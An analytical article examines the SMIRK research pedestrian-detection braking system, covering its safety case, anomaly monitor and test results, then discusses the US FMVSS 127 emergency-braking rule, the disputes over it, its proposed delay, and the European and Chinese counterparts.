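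This openness made the companies nervous about liability. They were so reluctant to be named that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what. RISE forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles. It also limits the safety case to the problems that machine learning introduces, assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, and gives no assurance for external tools.

### A very easy road

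SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Pedestrians must be upright, so the safety case does not cover someone sitting or lying on the road. Borg and colleagues chose these narrow conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case, which was still large.

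In its hazard workshop, the team rated ghost braking as only slightly less severe than a missed pedestrian, because it can also be fatal, and much harder for the driver to control. The project's main contribution is therefore a monitor that prevents ghost braking.

The workshop's rating of ghost braking makes sense for ordinary roads, where a car behind could hit the braking car. The tests, however, cover only a road without other traffic, so they can measure how often ghost braking happens but not how much harm it would do in traffic.

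### From radar echo to full braking

SMIRK looks at the camera image only once the radar reports a TTC below 4 s. The detector, a standard YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million learned parameters, then reports a pedestrian if its confidence reaches 0.448. If the autoencoder classifies the object as familiar and the rule engine classifies it as plausible, SMIRK brakes at full force.

This is an AND rule, which suits a team that worries mainly about ghost braking. The checks take little time. In the system tests, processing an image took a median of 22 ms and at most 52 ms, well within the 100 ms between images.

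The 4 s threshold comes from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system on which the team modelled SMIRK's architecture. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 m in 4 s, but it needs only about 21 m to stop at 9 m/s². Braking this early leaves plenty of time to recover from a few missed images. It would also annoy many drivers, because SMIRK brakes fully when an attentive driver may not yet have begun to slow down. The simulations had no human driver, so they could not measure this annoyance.

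### A monitor for the object instead of the scene

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. It had the problem described earlier, reacting to fog or nightfall but hardly to a single strange object. They then gave it only the area around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked better than cutting out a square centred on the object or padding the box with grey pixels to make a square.

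The autoencoder compresses the stretched picture to 1,024 numbers, and the monitor rejects the object if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues chose the threshold so that the monitor would reject roughly as many validation images as there were images of non-pedestrians. On that set, the number of pedestrians it wrongly rejects is therefore about equal to the number of other objects it wrongly accepts. This gives both errors the same weight, whereas a threshold based on harm would start from the consequences of each error. The threshold also depends on how many non-pedestrians the team put in the validation set.

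The monitor is off when the object is less than 10 m away, a distance the car covers in about half a second at 70 km/h. At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person, which the team attributes to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 m. The monitor was most accurate with the 30 m cut-off, but that would have left much of the approach unmonitored, so they chose 10 m.

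SMIRK also never reconsiders a rejected object. The team justifies this policy, "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", by noting that the ODD never contains more than one object.

Under this policy, whether SMIRK brakes for a real pedestrian depends on the first image. SMIRK brakes at once if the monitor accepts the pedestrian, but after a rejection it does not brake for them in the remaining 4 s before impact, even once the monitor is switched off at 10 m. A rejection that applied to only one image would do little harm that far from impact, because SMIRK could still brake on a later image. Making the rejection permanent wastes much of the spare time that the early threshold provides.

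### What the verification found

The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures. For each, the team generated 616 scenarios in which the figure crossed the road or moved along it, at 1 to 4 m/s and at distances of 10 to 100 m. They also simulated five basic shapes crossing the road, to represent objects the car should not brake for. The car with the camera stood still throughout.

Borg and colleagues used different figures for training, internal testing and final verification, so that the detector could not pass a test by memorizing the figures it was trained on. They trained it on a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual clothes, and a cylinder. For internal tests, they used two other adults, a sphere and a cone. The final verification used a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers who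 had not helped develop the model ran this verification on 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit used in the tests | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

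The detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 m, which is too many. The monitor cut them to 23 but raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. (One of the paper's tables gives 2,972 for this distance, but that is the number of misses within 80 m. Both round to 3.2%.) The first three rows are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images that contain a pedestrian, the miss rate within 50 m is about 3.4%.

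The limit in the last row is looser than the team's written requirement, under which at most 1% of five-image sequences may contain two or more misses. Borg and colleagues report this requirement as met, but with the monitor, 2.3% of sequences contain two or more misses. Without the monitor, SMIRK meets the requirement but breaks the limit on false positives, so neither version meets every requirement as written.

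The last row also shows that the misses cluster. If SMIRK missed each image independently at its average rate within 80 m, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more misses. The actual figure is about six times as high.

The false-positive rate of 0.21% is misleadingly low because 96% of the images within 80 m contain a pedestrian. Only about 5,900 of the 158,066 images contain none, but they produced 306 of the 330 false positives, so the detector reported a pedestrian in about 5% of them. On a real country road, where most images contain no pedestrian, the rate per image could be much higher or lower than 0.21%, depending on how often the car meets something that triggers a false detection.

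The monitor rejected all 306 of these. Overall, it removed 93% of the false positives within 80 m and rejected 3.2% of the correct detections within 50 m, nearly the same rates as in the earlier example of a veto's benefits and drawbacks.

### Who lost protection

The average miss rate conceals a large difference between the three people in the verification data. The table counts misses at all distances.

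| Person | Misses, detector alone | Misses with the monitor | Added by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker (the only adult man) | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. The detector had recognised him slightly more often than the woman, so the problem lies in the monitor. The most likely explanation is that the monitor classed him as unfamiliar because it was trained on people in casual and business clothes. This is an inference, as the team did not investigate the cause. He was the only man in the test, so we cannot conclude from the data that the monitor is biased against men.

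All the added misses occurred within 50 m, where braking is most urgent. Borg and colleagues do not report a miss rate for the worker at that distance, but their data allow an estimate. The child appears in 30,731 images within 50 m, and the worker should appear in about as many, because the team generated the same 616 scenarios for each pedestrian. The monitor alone therefore made SMIRK miss the worker in about 8.3% of these images. Adding the detector's own misses could raise this to 8.5%. Both rates exceed the 7% limit.

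The team did repeat their checks for one group, children, whom they considered the most difficult. Most of SMIRK's misses occurred when the child was more than 80 m away, beyond the range of the requirements. Within 50 m, SMIRK missed the child in only 0.81% of images. The team would have found the problem if they had checked the worker.

They had also balanced the data by sex and age, using Swedish accident statistics. Half of the figures in the full data set are men, compared with 57% of the pedestrians killed in Sweden. This balance did not help with the worker, because his clothing was probably what set him apart.

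The problem did not show up in the internal tests either. With the two adults in that data set, the monitor removed 431 of 444 false positives within 80 m and added only 20 misses, compared with 2,762 in the verification data. The number of misses an autoencoder adds can thus depend almost entirely on which people appear in the test, and three people are far too few to estimate it for the public.

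These are counts of images, so they do not measure how many encounters would end without braking. The 2,546 added misses could come from about two dozen of the worker's 616 scenarios or from most of them. Because SMIRK never re-evaluates a rejected object, the number of encounters matters much more than the number of images.

### Why a false positive is often not ghost braking

The monitor let through 23 false positives within 80 m. All of them were real pedestrians, but the detector's boxes around them were too inaccurate to count as correct. Engineers usually score a box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where it overlaps the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. SMIRK's team counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5, and as a false positive if it was lower.

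Under this rule, small placement errors matter more for small, distant figures. Suppose a distant child fills a box 4 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall, and the detector draws a box of the right size but 1 pixel too far to the side and 2 pixels too low. The boxes overlap in 3 × 10 = 30 pixels and together cover 66, so the IoU is 0.45 and the detection counts as false. For a nearby person who fills 40 by 120 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.92. This explains why 507 of the child's 512 false positives occurred at more than 80 m.

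The simulator's box, which is treated as correct, can also be misleading. In one of the team's examples, the detector's box covers most of a pedestrian, but a single pixel of the body apparently extends below it. The simulator's box includes that pixel, so it is much larger and the IoU drops to 0.3.

If any of these people were in the car's path, braking would be right. Borg and colleagues therefore use "false positive" only when scoring the detector, and "ghost braking" when the car brakes unnecessarily. They found that newcomers to the project struggled with the distinction, and they recommend training everyone involved.

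Conversely, a low false-positive count does not show that ghost braking is rare. A detector can have few false positives because its boxes fit well, yet still mistake traffic signs for people. Measuring ghost braking requires a test of the whole system.

### Braking in the simulator

Six features of a pedestrian encounter, including the person's appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team selected 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values from any two features at least once. In the same way, they reduced 324 combinations for basic shapes to 13. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

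SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In 20 of those, it braked so early that the car never came closer than 12 m to the pedestrian. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with shapes. The repeated runs also passed.

In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. The test counted as a success because SMIRK had issued a brake command.

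The second result is puzzling. If the pedestrian ran at 3 m/s, the speed in the test plan, a car that braked at 9 m/s² from the start would have had just enough room to stop. Borg and colleagues report no delay between the radar showing a TTC below 4 s and SMIRK starting to brake. The time must have been lost before that radar reading or after the brake command, and their measure covers neither period.

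In about half of the pedestrian scenarios, the car's recorded starting speed was also outside the range set in the test plan. One scenario planned for 15 to 20 m/s began at 3.7 m/s. The 25 runs may therefore not include every pair of values, as they were intended to.

SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four scenarios that featured him and in the four repeated runs. This is mildly reassuring, but eight runs can easily miss a serious problem. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in one encounter out of ten, it would still pass eight independent runs 43% of the time. The evidence about ghost braking is equally weak. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were independent, they would support only the conclusion that SMIRK brakes for such shapes in fewer than about 11% of encounters.

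### Tracing the argument

The safety case follows the AMLAS method and starts from a single system-wide requirement that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this requirement into two parts.

The "if" half becomes a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a TTC below 4 s. The team derived from it the numerical limits in the verification table, limits on position error and processing time, and requirements that detection work for every upright posture, size and appearance. These determined what the images had to contain, such as partly hidden people and all the angles from which the camera might capture them. The evidence consists of automated checks of the images, the independent verification, the simulated scenarios and a log of known weaknesses. Reviewers from the partner organisations also formally inspected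 the requirements and the data specification.

The "only if" half becomes a requirement to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The monitor and its test results are the evidence that SMIRK meets this requirement.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because looking unfamiliar is not the same as not being a pedestrian. A statue may resemble the people in the training data and pass the monitor, and the monitor may reject a real person in unusual clothes. The monitor can therefore satisfy the "only if" half by violating the "if" half. The worker's results are an example, and they also conflict with the requirement that detection work for people of any appearance. The safety case tests each half against its own limits but doesn't weigh the gain in one against the loss in the other.

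The argument must also show that the car responds acceptably once the monitor rejects something. SMIRK leaves the driver in control. The monitor's developers, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, had earlier envisioned switching to a "safe track", a simpler program without machine learning that engineers could certify by conventional methods (*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, 2019). SMIRK has no such program, so the case for a veto depends on the high controllability rating and on an attentive driver.

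### Where the limits came from

A miss rate of 3.2% is reassuring only if the 7% limit has a sound basis. Borg and colleagues took the related requirement of 93% accuracy from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues give 0.93 as an example of how to write a measurable requirement, not as a safe level for emergency braking. Borg and colleagues say the limits on misses and false positives were inspired by the 2019 work by Henriksson and colleagues, which proposes data sets and measures for comparing monitors. The 7% figure is probably just 100% minus 93%.

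The team tested whether the 93% limit was suitable for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. The results show that the system could work with this limit in the scenarios tested, but not that a car that misses pedestrians in 7% of images is safe enough. The misses may be harmless if they are brief and scattered, but if they all involve the same people, one pedestrian in 14 may have no protection. A limit based on risk would start from the number of pedestrians for whom the car is allowed to fail to brake, and would count whole encounters instead of single images.

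Most of the other requirements come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which studies a self-driving car that must stop comfortably at a crossing. The paper sets 50 m as the distance at which the car must decide to stop from 60 km/h, assuming that it loses 20 km/h every second and so stops in 3 s. A car travelling at a constant 60 km/h would cover 50 m in that time, but one that slows steadily covers only 25 m. The chosen distance is therefore twice what braking requires, which errs on the safe side.

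The rule of at most one miss in five images transfers less well. Gauerhof and colleagues' camera took 30 images a second, so five images spanned 0.17 s. At SMIRK's ten images a second, they span 0.5 s, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 m. Gauerhof and colleagues also left unnecessary stopping out of their study, so SMIRK's team had to set its own limit for false positives.

In a later doctoral thesis that includes the SMIRK work, Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's monitor, described the safety requirements in these studies as "for research purpose only". Developers of a real system would have to set their own. The description fits the 7% limit, so meeting that limit is evidence about the method of building a safety case, but little evidence that the braking is safe.

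### What the simulator left out

Every image of the road came from the simulator, and apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly changes from one scenario to the next. The images were so clean that the detector located pedestrians with a median error of 1 cm and a maximum of 13 cm, when the allowed error was 50 cm. It would almost certainly do worse on real images.

The largest gap is in examples of things that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road records signs, animals, bushes and litter without anyone planning it, and the detector learns from these images that such things are not people. The simulator shows only what an engineer adds. About 2% of the development images had no pedestrian, and most of those showed an empty road. Only 0.23% of the development images contained any other object, and it was always a cylinder.

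The results suggest that this was too little. The team had set the detector's confidence threshold to give false positives in 0.1% of the development images. Within 80 m, the rate was 0.42% in the internal tests, which used the sphere and the cone, and 0.21% in the verification, which used the cube and the pyramid. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to specify enough negative examples for simulated data.

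The monitor rejected all the new shapes within 80 m, but this was an easy test because a plain cube looks almost nothing like a person. A scarecrow, a statue or a picture of a person on the back of a van would be much harder to reject, and any of them could cause ghost braking if the radar also detected an obstacle.

The radar was also simplified, with one signature for all the pedestrians and another, based on a sphere, for all the shapes. A real child may reflect less than an adult, and an echo can vary as a person turns. Since SMIRK does not process the camera image until the radar detects an object, a weak echo could prevent braking however good the detector is. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed their system test results.

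A safety case can rely on a simulator if there is evidence that it represents reality well enough for the claim. Hawkins and colleagues note that a simulator may need its own assurance process. SMIRK's safety case does not include one. In earlier work, the SMIRK team had found that nearly identical scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators. The team recommends moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing simulated tests with physical ones.

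Henriksson's thesis gives some idea of what to expect from such a move. Monitors that worked well on small, simple images often needed considerable tuning before they were useful on realistic road scenes. Henriksson considers the experiments too few to support general conclusions and recommends that carmakers test monitors on large fleets.

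## What regulators require and test

SMIRK's developers chose their own limits on misses and false positives. Carmakers selling in the United States also have to meet a legal standard, which uses track tests to check whether the whole car stops in time. In 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in May 2024, and carmakers petitioned against it within weeks. NHTSA (2024) made small changes that November and rejected the main objections. The standard takes effect for most new cars and light trucks in September 2029, unless NHTSA finalizes a delay it proposed in November 2026.

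| Requirement | Effect on the designer |
|---|---|
| Warn the driver and brake automatically at 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles and 10 to 73 km/h for pedestrians | AEB may not cut out at a speed within these ranges |
| Avoid all contact in track tests at up to 100 km/h | Braking limits and confirmation delays must leave room for a full stop |
| Pass two false-activation tests | The car must ignore two known causes of ghost braking |
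| Detect malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and show a warning light | A fallback that performs below the standard must switch the light on |
| Have no control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off | Drivers cannot easily get rid of a system that brakes for nothing |

### What the no-contact rule allows

The standard does not specify how hard the car must brake or when it must start, but in some tests the car has to stop from 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) behind a stationary vehicle without help from the driver. (In the fastest tests, a robot also presses the brake pedal, as a driver might after a warning.) Braking at 9 m/s², the car needs 27 m to stop and must start when the time to collision (TTC) is 1.2 s. A designer may cap braking at 5 m/s², but the car then needs 49 m and must start at a TTC of 2.2 s.

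Limits on total speed reduction are a bigger problem. A car travelling at 80 km/h that releases its brakes after slowing by 50 km/h, as older Teslas did, would hit the stationary vehicle at 30 km/h and fail the test.

The standard requires AEB to operate above 100 km/h but does not test how well it performs at those speeds. The carmakers asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent", and it refused, saying that its definition of AEB and the ordinary meaning of "imminent" were clear enough. A car travelling at 145 km/h that starts braking at 9 m/s² when TTC is 1.5 s still hits a stationary vehicle at about 83 km/h. But braking has removed two-thirds of its kinetic energy by then, so the requirement is worth having even without a test.

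A car cannot fail the collision tests by braking too early. In November 2024, NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from the test with a vehicle ahead, to make clear that the test does not assess when braking starts. A car that brakes fully at a time to collision of 4 s, as SMIRK does, could pass every collision test and still be intolerable to drive.

The two false-activation tests provide the only direct check on ghost braking. In the tests, as NHTSA described them in its 2023 proposal, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and through the gap between two parked vehicles. The plate mainly tests radar, because flat metal can return a strong echo. The gap tests whether the car can tell an object beside its path from one in it. Neither test includes a shadow, a statue or a picture of a person on a van, which are harder for a camera-based detector. Passing a few track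 runs also provides almost no evidence about whether the car brakes needlessly once in a million kilometres.

### Warning lights and the missing off switch

The malfunction rule affects monitors and fallbacks more than any other part of the standard does. The car must warn the driver if it detects a fault or reduces its own performance so far that it would fail the tests. For example, if a car responds to a dirty camera by relying on radar and no longer brakes for pedestrians, it must show the warning light.

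The rule is less clear about vetoes. A monitor that rejects one doubtful detection of a pedestrian has reduced the car's performance for that person, but drivers would soon ignore a warning light that came on for every rejected detection. The carmakers asked for more precise terms and a test procedure. NHTSA turned down both requests in 2024, saying the requirement was adequate as written.

The standard lets the car deactivate AEB automatically in certain situations, but it prohibits a button solely for deactivating AEB, which the carmakers wanted to offer. A button would let drivers protect themselves from a car that repeatedly brakes for no reason, but many would press it after one bad experience and leave AEB off. Without a button, the carmaker has to fix the problem. Until it does, the driver can only override each false braking as it happens, which most people in the simulator study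 by Paula and colleagues failed to do.

### Why one clean run is not enough

A car fails a test if it makes contact in even one run. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, and other petitioners asked NHTSA to pass a car that avoided contact in, for example, five out of seven runs, but NHTSA refused.

Whether a car must pass a test on a single run or in five of seven runs greatly affects how reliable it needs to be. Suppose a car avoids contact in 90% of runs. Its chance of passing one test is 90% with a single run and 97% under the five-of-seven rule. Its chance of passing 20 different tests is 12% with single runs and 59% under the five-of-seven rule. To have a 95% chance of passing 20 single-run tests, a car can fail only about once in 390 runs.

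Cars also vary from run to run. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA's own research on three vehicles, in which TTC at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 s. If a car that should just stop in time from 40 km/h brakes 0.15 s late, it hits the target at about 20 km/h. From 80 km/h, it hits at about 28 km/h. Designers must therefore set the system to brake earlier than necessary to stop in time, so that even its latest braking is early enough. NHTSA replied that variation between cars is the manufacturer's responsibility, as it is under every other safety standard. That is fair, but it doesn't address how the extra margin affects ghost braking.

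The two sides also disagreed about whether any car could comply. NHTSA says one vehicle it tested met the requirements, although nobody had designed it to do so and it cost less than the average car. But it also reports that in five tests where the vehicle ahead braked, the best performer touched that vehicle three times, at about 5 km/h or less. A different car avoided contact in every run of the 80 km/h version.

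In that version, both cars travel at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes. If it brakes at half of g (4.9 m/s²), the car behind must reach full braking of 9 m/s² within about 1.5 s to avoid hitting it. A car that made contact at 5 km/h needed at most another 25 cm to avoid the collision. So NHTSA was right that the technology was close, although no car had shown that it could pass every test every time, as the Alliance pointed out.

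Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety were more encouraging for NHTSA. The share of cars that avoided hitting a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

### The 0.35 s scenario

The carmakers' main safety argument was that stricter tests would cause more ghost braking and more rear-end crashes. The Alliance submitted a simulation of a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. In one version of this test, the car must respond within 0.35 s to avoid contact. The Alliance argued that a human driver following the car cannot react that fast and will probably hit it.

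The second half of this argument is weak. The gap between the cars gives the driver behind more than 0.35 s to react. If both cars brake equally hard from 50 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react, a gap of 21 m is enough, whether the braking system had 0.35 s or 3 s to decide. A rear-end crash after a real emergency stop is also a different problem from ghost braking, because the alternative to stopping was hitting a pedestrian.

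The 0.35 s figure is a bigger problem for the measures around the detector. At ten images a second, the car gets three images in that time. If the 0.35 s must also cover the brakes' response time, and that is 0.2 s, the car gets only one. It then has no time to wait for several detections in a row, for a slower second sensor to agree, or for a monitor that judges a sequence of images. The standard therefore discourages some of the checks that prevent ghost braking, in the situation where they take the most time. A designer can reduce this problem by skipping confirmation only for objects that suddenly appear close to the car, but those detections will be less reliable than the rest.

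Toyota noted that the faster a car is travelling, the earlier it must brake, and that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. The car may therefore brake hard just before the vehicle ahead speeds up or turns off the road. Early braking can also interrupt the car's own driver, who can still swerve until about 1 s before impact. A car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary vehicle must brake 1.2 s before impact. Adding 0.2 s for the brakes to respond and 0.15 s for variation means that the system must decide to brake almost 1.6 s before impact. This leaves about half a second in which the car may brake even though its driver was just about to change lanes.

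Lower test speeds would ease both problems, but they would also remove protection from some of the crashes that kill people. 110km.ru's *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), a Russian report on the standard, cites NHTSA's figures for 2019, when 60% of fatal rear-end crashes happened on roads with speed limits of up to 60 mph (97 km/h) and the rest on faster roads.

### NHTSA's answer and its missing comparison

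NHTSA called the carmakers' claims largely speculative because they had supplied no data on how often ghost braking would increase. The objection is strong because these companies can record automatic braking in their customers' cars. Li Auto published the ratio of justified to false decisions in its system, and nothing in the dispute explains why American, Japanese and German companies could not have supplied similar data.

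But NHTSA had no data either. It assumed in its analysis that ghost braking would stay as frequent as in current cars, and acknowledged that a different assumption would reduce the estimated benefit. If engineers make an existing system brake earlier and change nothing else, ghost braking will probably increase. Li Auto's results show that it need not increase if they also improve the detector. NHTSA's assumption therefore depends on better detectors. NHTSA also said it believed that well-designed systems would not produce false positives, which is hard to reconcile with its own tests, where false positives occurred, or with what is known about learned detectors.

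NHTSA argued that the uncertainty did not matter because the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story, gives figures consistent with this ratio, with costs of $354 million a year and net benefits of $5.82 to $7.26 billion. Additional ghost braking would have to do almost $6 billion of harm a year before the country would be better off without the rule.

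That comparison is between the rule and no rule, but the carmakers were asking for a milder rule. Volkswagen and Toyota wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that, among pedestrians, this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 moderate injuries, three serious ones and one death, a loss worth $179.1 million. It could not precisely estimate the loss in crashes between vehicles. The milder rule could therefore be better if the strict rule caused even a few hundred million dollars' worth of additional ghost braking a year, though both would be far better than no rule.

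If the average rear-end crash cost $20,000 (an invented figure), $179.1 million would equal the cost of about 9,000 crashes, only 0.4% of the 2.2 million rear-end crashes that police recorded in 2019. NHTSA's ratio of 17 to 1 does not rule out an effect of that size.

### What a 10 km/h allowance would have changed

The milder rule would hardly have reduced ghost braking, though. A car braking at 9 m/s² travels 43 cm while slowing from 10 km/h to a stop, so a car that may hit the target at 10 km/h can start braking 43 cm later than one that must stop. At 80 km/h, a car covers that distance in 0.02 s, which is much less than the time between two camera images and too short for any monitor or confirmation rule to use.

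The allowance would have made the tests much easier to pass. The best car's three contacts were all at about 5 km/h or less, so they would have counted as passes. The request was reasonable for companies worried about certification, but it was a poor remedy for the problem they described. To give the detector more time, a rule would have to lower the test speeds, make the hidden pedestrian visible earlier, or accept much faster impacts.

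The petitioners also argued that NHTSA already tolerates slow impacts, because AEB is not required to work below 10 km/h. NHTSA answered that this exemption exists because drivers have more time to react at such speeds and AEB has trouble in tight spaces such as car parks. Once a car has detected a pedestrian and started to brake, neither reason justifies releasing the brakes before the danger is over. NHTSA also estimated a 75% chance of minor injury even when a car hits a pedestrian at 5 mph (8 km/h) or less.

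### Leaving ghost braking to recalls

NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and make manufacturers repair them, rather than setting a limit on ghost braking. The Alliance objected that this was unfair, comparing ghost braking to early airbags, which sometimes injured people because they had to inflate so forcefully to meet the government's test. NHTSA eventually solved the airbag problem by changing the standard.

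NHTSA rejected the comparison. It said the force of those airbags was necessary to pass their test, whereas false braking is a failure by engineers trying to pass the braking test. It instead likened false braking to airbag inflators that burst and throw out debris, which manufacturers have had to recall. It also argued that false braking occurs in too many different situations for a fixed test to cover, and that investigators can weigh the circumstances of each case.

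A learned detector falls somewhere between the two comparisons. No carmaker can reduce false detections to zero, so a rule that requires faster braking makes some of them more likely, as the airbag rule did with injuries. But the standard does not require any particular number of false detections, and a company with a better detector or a second sensor can meet it with fewer. Case-by-case investigation is better suited to a bad software version that brakes at every overpass than to a small increase in false braking across the whole fleet, because each company's cars might then look acceptable when compared with everyone else's.

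NHTSA could have set a maximum rate of false activations and required carmakers to report whether they met it, but it would have needed to decide how to count them. An unneeded tap of the brakes and an unneeded full stop on a motorway are both false activations, but only the second is likely to cause a crash. No petitioner suggested such a limit, and NHTSA notes that the Alliance proposed no specific alternative.

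### The proposal to wait until 2031

The Alliance sued in January 2025, three days before the change of administration. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court paused the case that February while the government reviewed the rule. NHTSA (2025) separately postponed the November amendments until 20 March 2025 but left the September 2029 deadline unchanged.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the 2029 deadline. Large carmakers would have until 1 September 2031, and small manufacturers until 1 September 2032. The title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the release announces a notice of proposed rulemaking. The public has 60 days from the notice's publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA issues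 a final rule. Several outlets repeated the headline. For example, FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports the extension as final.

NHTSA bases the proposal on preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which AEB systems had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The notice, as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, says there is "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" in time, and that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore legally sell, some vehicles.

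NHTSA now asks whether nearly all cars will be ready, which is a different standard of proof from the one it applied in 2024, when it held that one good car was enough because the law lets it set standards that force carmakers to develop new technology. Both approaches are legitimate, and the new tests do not contradict the old ones, since a few good models can coexist with many poor ones. But results from 2025 models are weak evidence of how 2029 models will perform. Carmakers had little reason to make a 2025 car meet a rule that was four years away and under challenge in court, and the insurance institute's results had improved greatly in a single year.

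Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She noted that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the Transportation Department is speeding up the approval of self-driving vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The first point proves little, because a car can have AEB and still hit a pedestrian at night. The second has more force, though a robotaxi can carry far more expensive sensors than a family car. The insurance institute had earlier welcomed the rule but called even the original 2029 deadline unnecessarily late (IIHS-HLDI, 2024).

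The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposal but also wants the requirements changed. Boursorama quotes him as warning that under the current standard, cars with AEB would become unpredictable and erratic, and that companies might stop selling some models. A delay alone does not meet this objection, because if strict tests cause ghost braking in 2029, they will also cause it in 2031 unless detectors improve.

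NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths a year. If two years of new cars lost that whole benefit, the delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over time. The number should be lower, because many of those cars will meet part of the standard anyway. NHTSA can weigh these deaths only against the ghost braking that a rushed rollout might cause, which it still has not estimated. The most useful part of the proposal may therefore be its request for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Carmakers could respond by reporting ghost braking per million kilometres for the same model before and after they tuned it to pass the tests.

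The proposal also adds the test of malfunction warnings that NHTSA had refused two years earlier. According to 110km.ru, the warning light must come on within 15 s of the car starting or of a fault occurring during driving. At 80 km/h, a car covers 333 m in that time, so the light helps only with faults that last, such as a disconnected camera. The test also covers only faults that the car can recognise, which excludes a detector's failure to spot a pedestrian in a clear image.

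### Europe and China

UN Regulation No. 152, which took effect in January 2020, sets the rules for AEB in cars in the European Union, Japan and many other countries. It specifies some requirements that NHTSA left to designers. The system must command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². If it can anticipate a collision with another vehicle early enough, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 s before it brakes. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h and brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking by a TTC of 0.9 s to avoid a collision, so it must warn the driver by a TTC of 1.7 s.

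The regulation is also less strict than the American standard. It covers speeds only up to 60 km/h, and it allows collisions at reduced speed in its faster tests and a limited number of failed runs. As under the UN rule for trucks, drivers can interrupt the braking with a deliberate action. Carmakers may fit an off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions and AEB turns back on the next time the car starts. Later amendments made the tests stricter and added cyclists.

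The UN regulation relies less on fixed tests for ghost braking. It requires carmakers to avoid automatic braking in situations where a driver would see no danger, and they must satisfy an approval authority that they have done so before the car goes on sale. In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own cars. Prior approval lets the authority ask about a wide range of false alarms, but the result depends on how much its engineers know and how persistently they question the carmaker.

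Euro NCAP has no legal power, but buyers and carmakers take its safety ratings seriously. Since 2026 it has rated crash avoidance as a separate stage alongside safe driving, crash protection and care after a crash. Its ratings can give partial credit, so a car that slows from 60 to 10 km/h can score better than one that does not brake, whereas the American standard would fail both. NHTSA borrowed from Euro NCAP's tests, including the range of gaps between the two cars when the one in front brakes.

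China began with a voluntary standard for passenger cars, GB/T 39901, in 2021. Its industry ministry proposed a mandatory replacement in 2025, which brings China closer to the American and UN approach of making AEB a condition of sale.

### What a track test misses in a learned model

All these rules mainly set requirements for what the car does. The UN regulation also requires an audit of the safety design of the electronics, but none of the rules covers the training images, the detector's error rate or the monitor's vetoes. Testing the car's behavior lets regulators use the same test for cameras, radars and future sensors, and run it without the company's cooperation.

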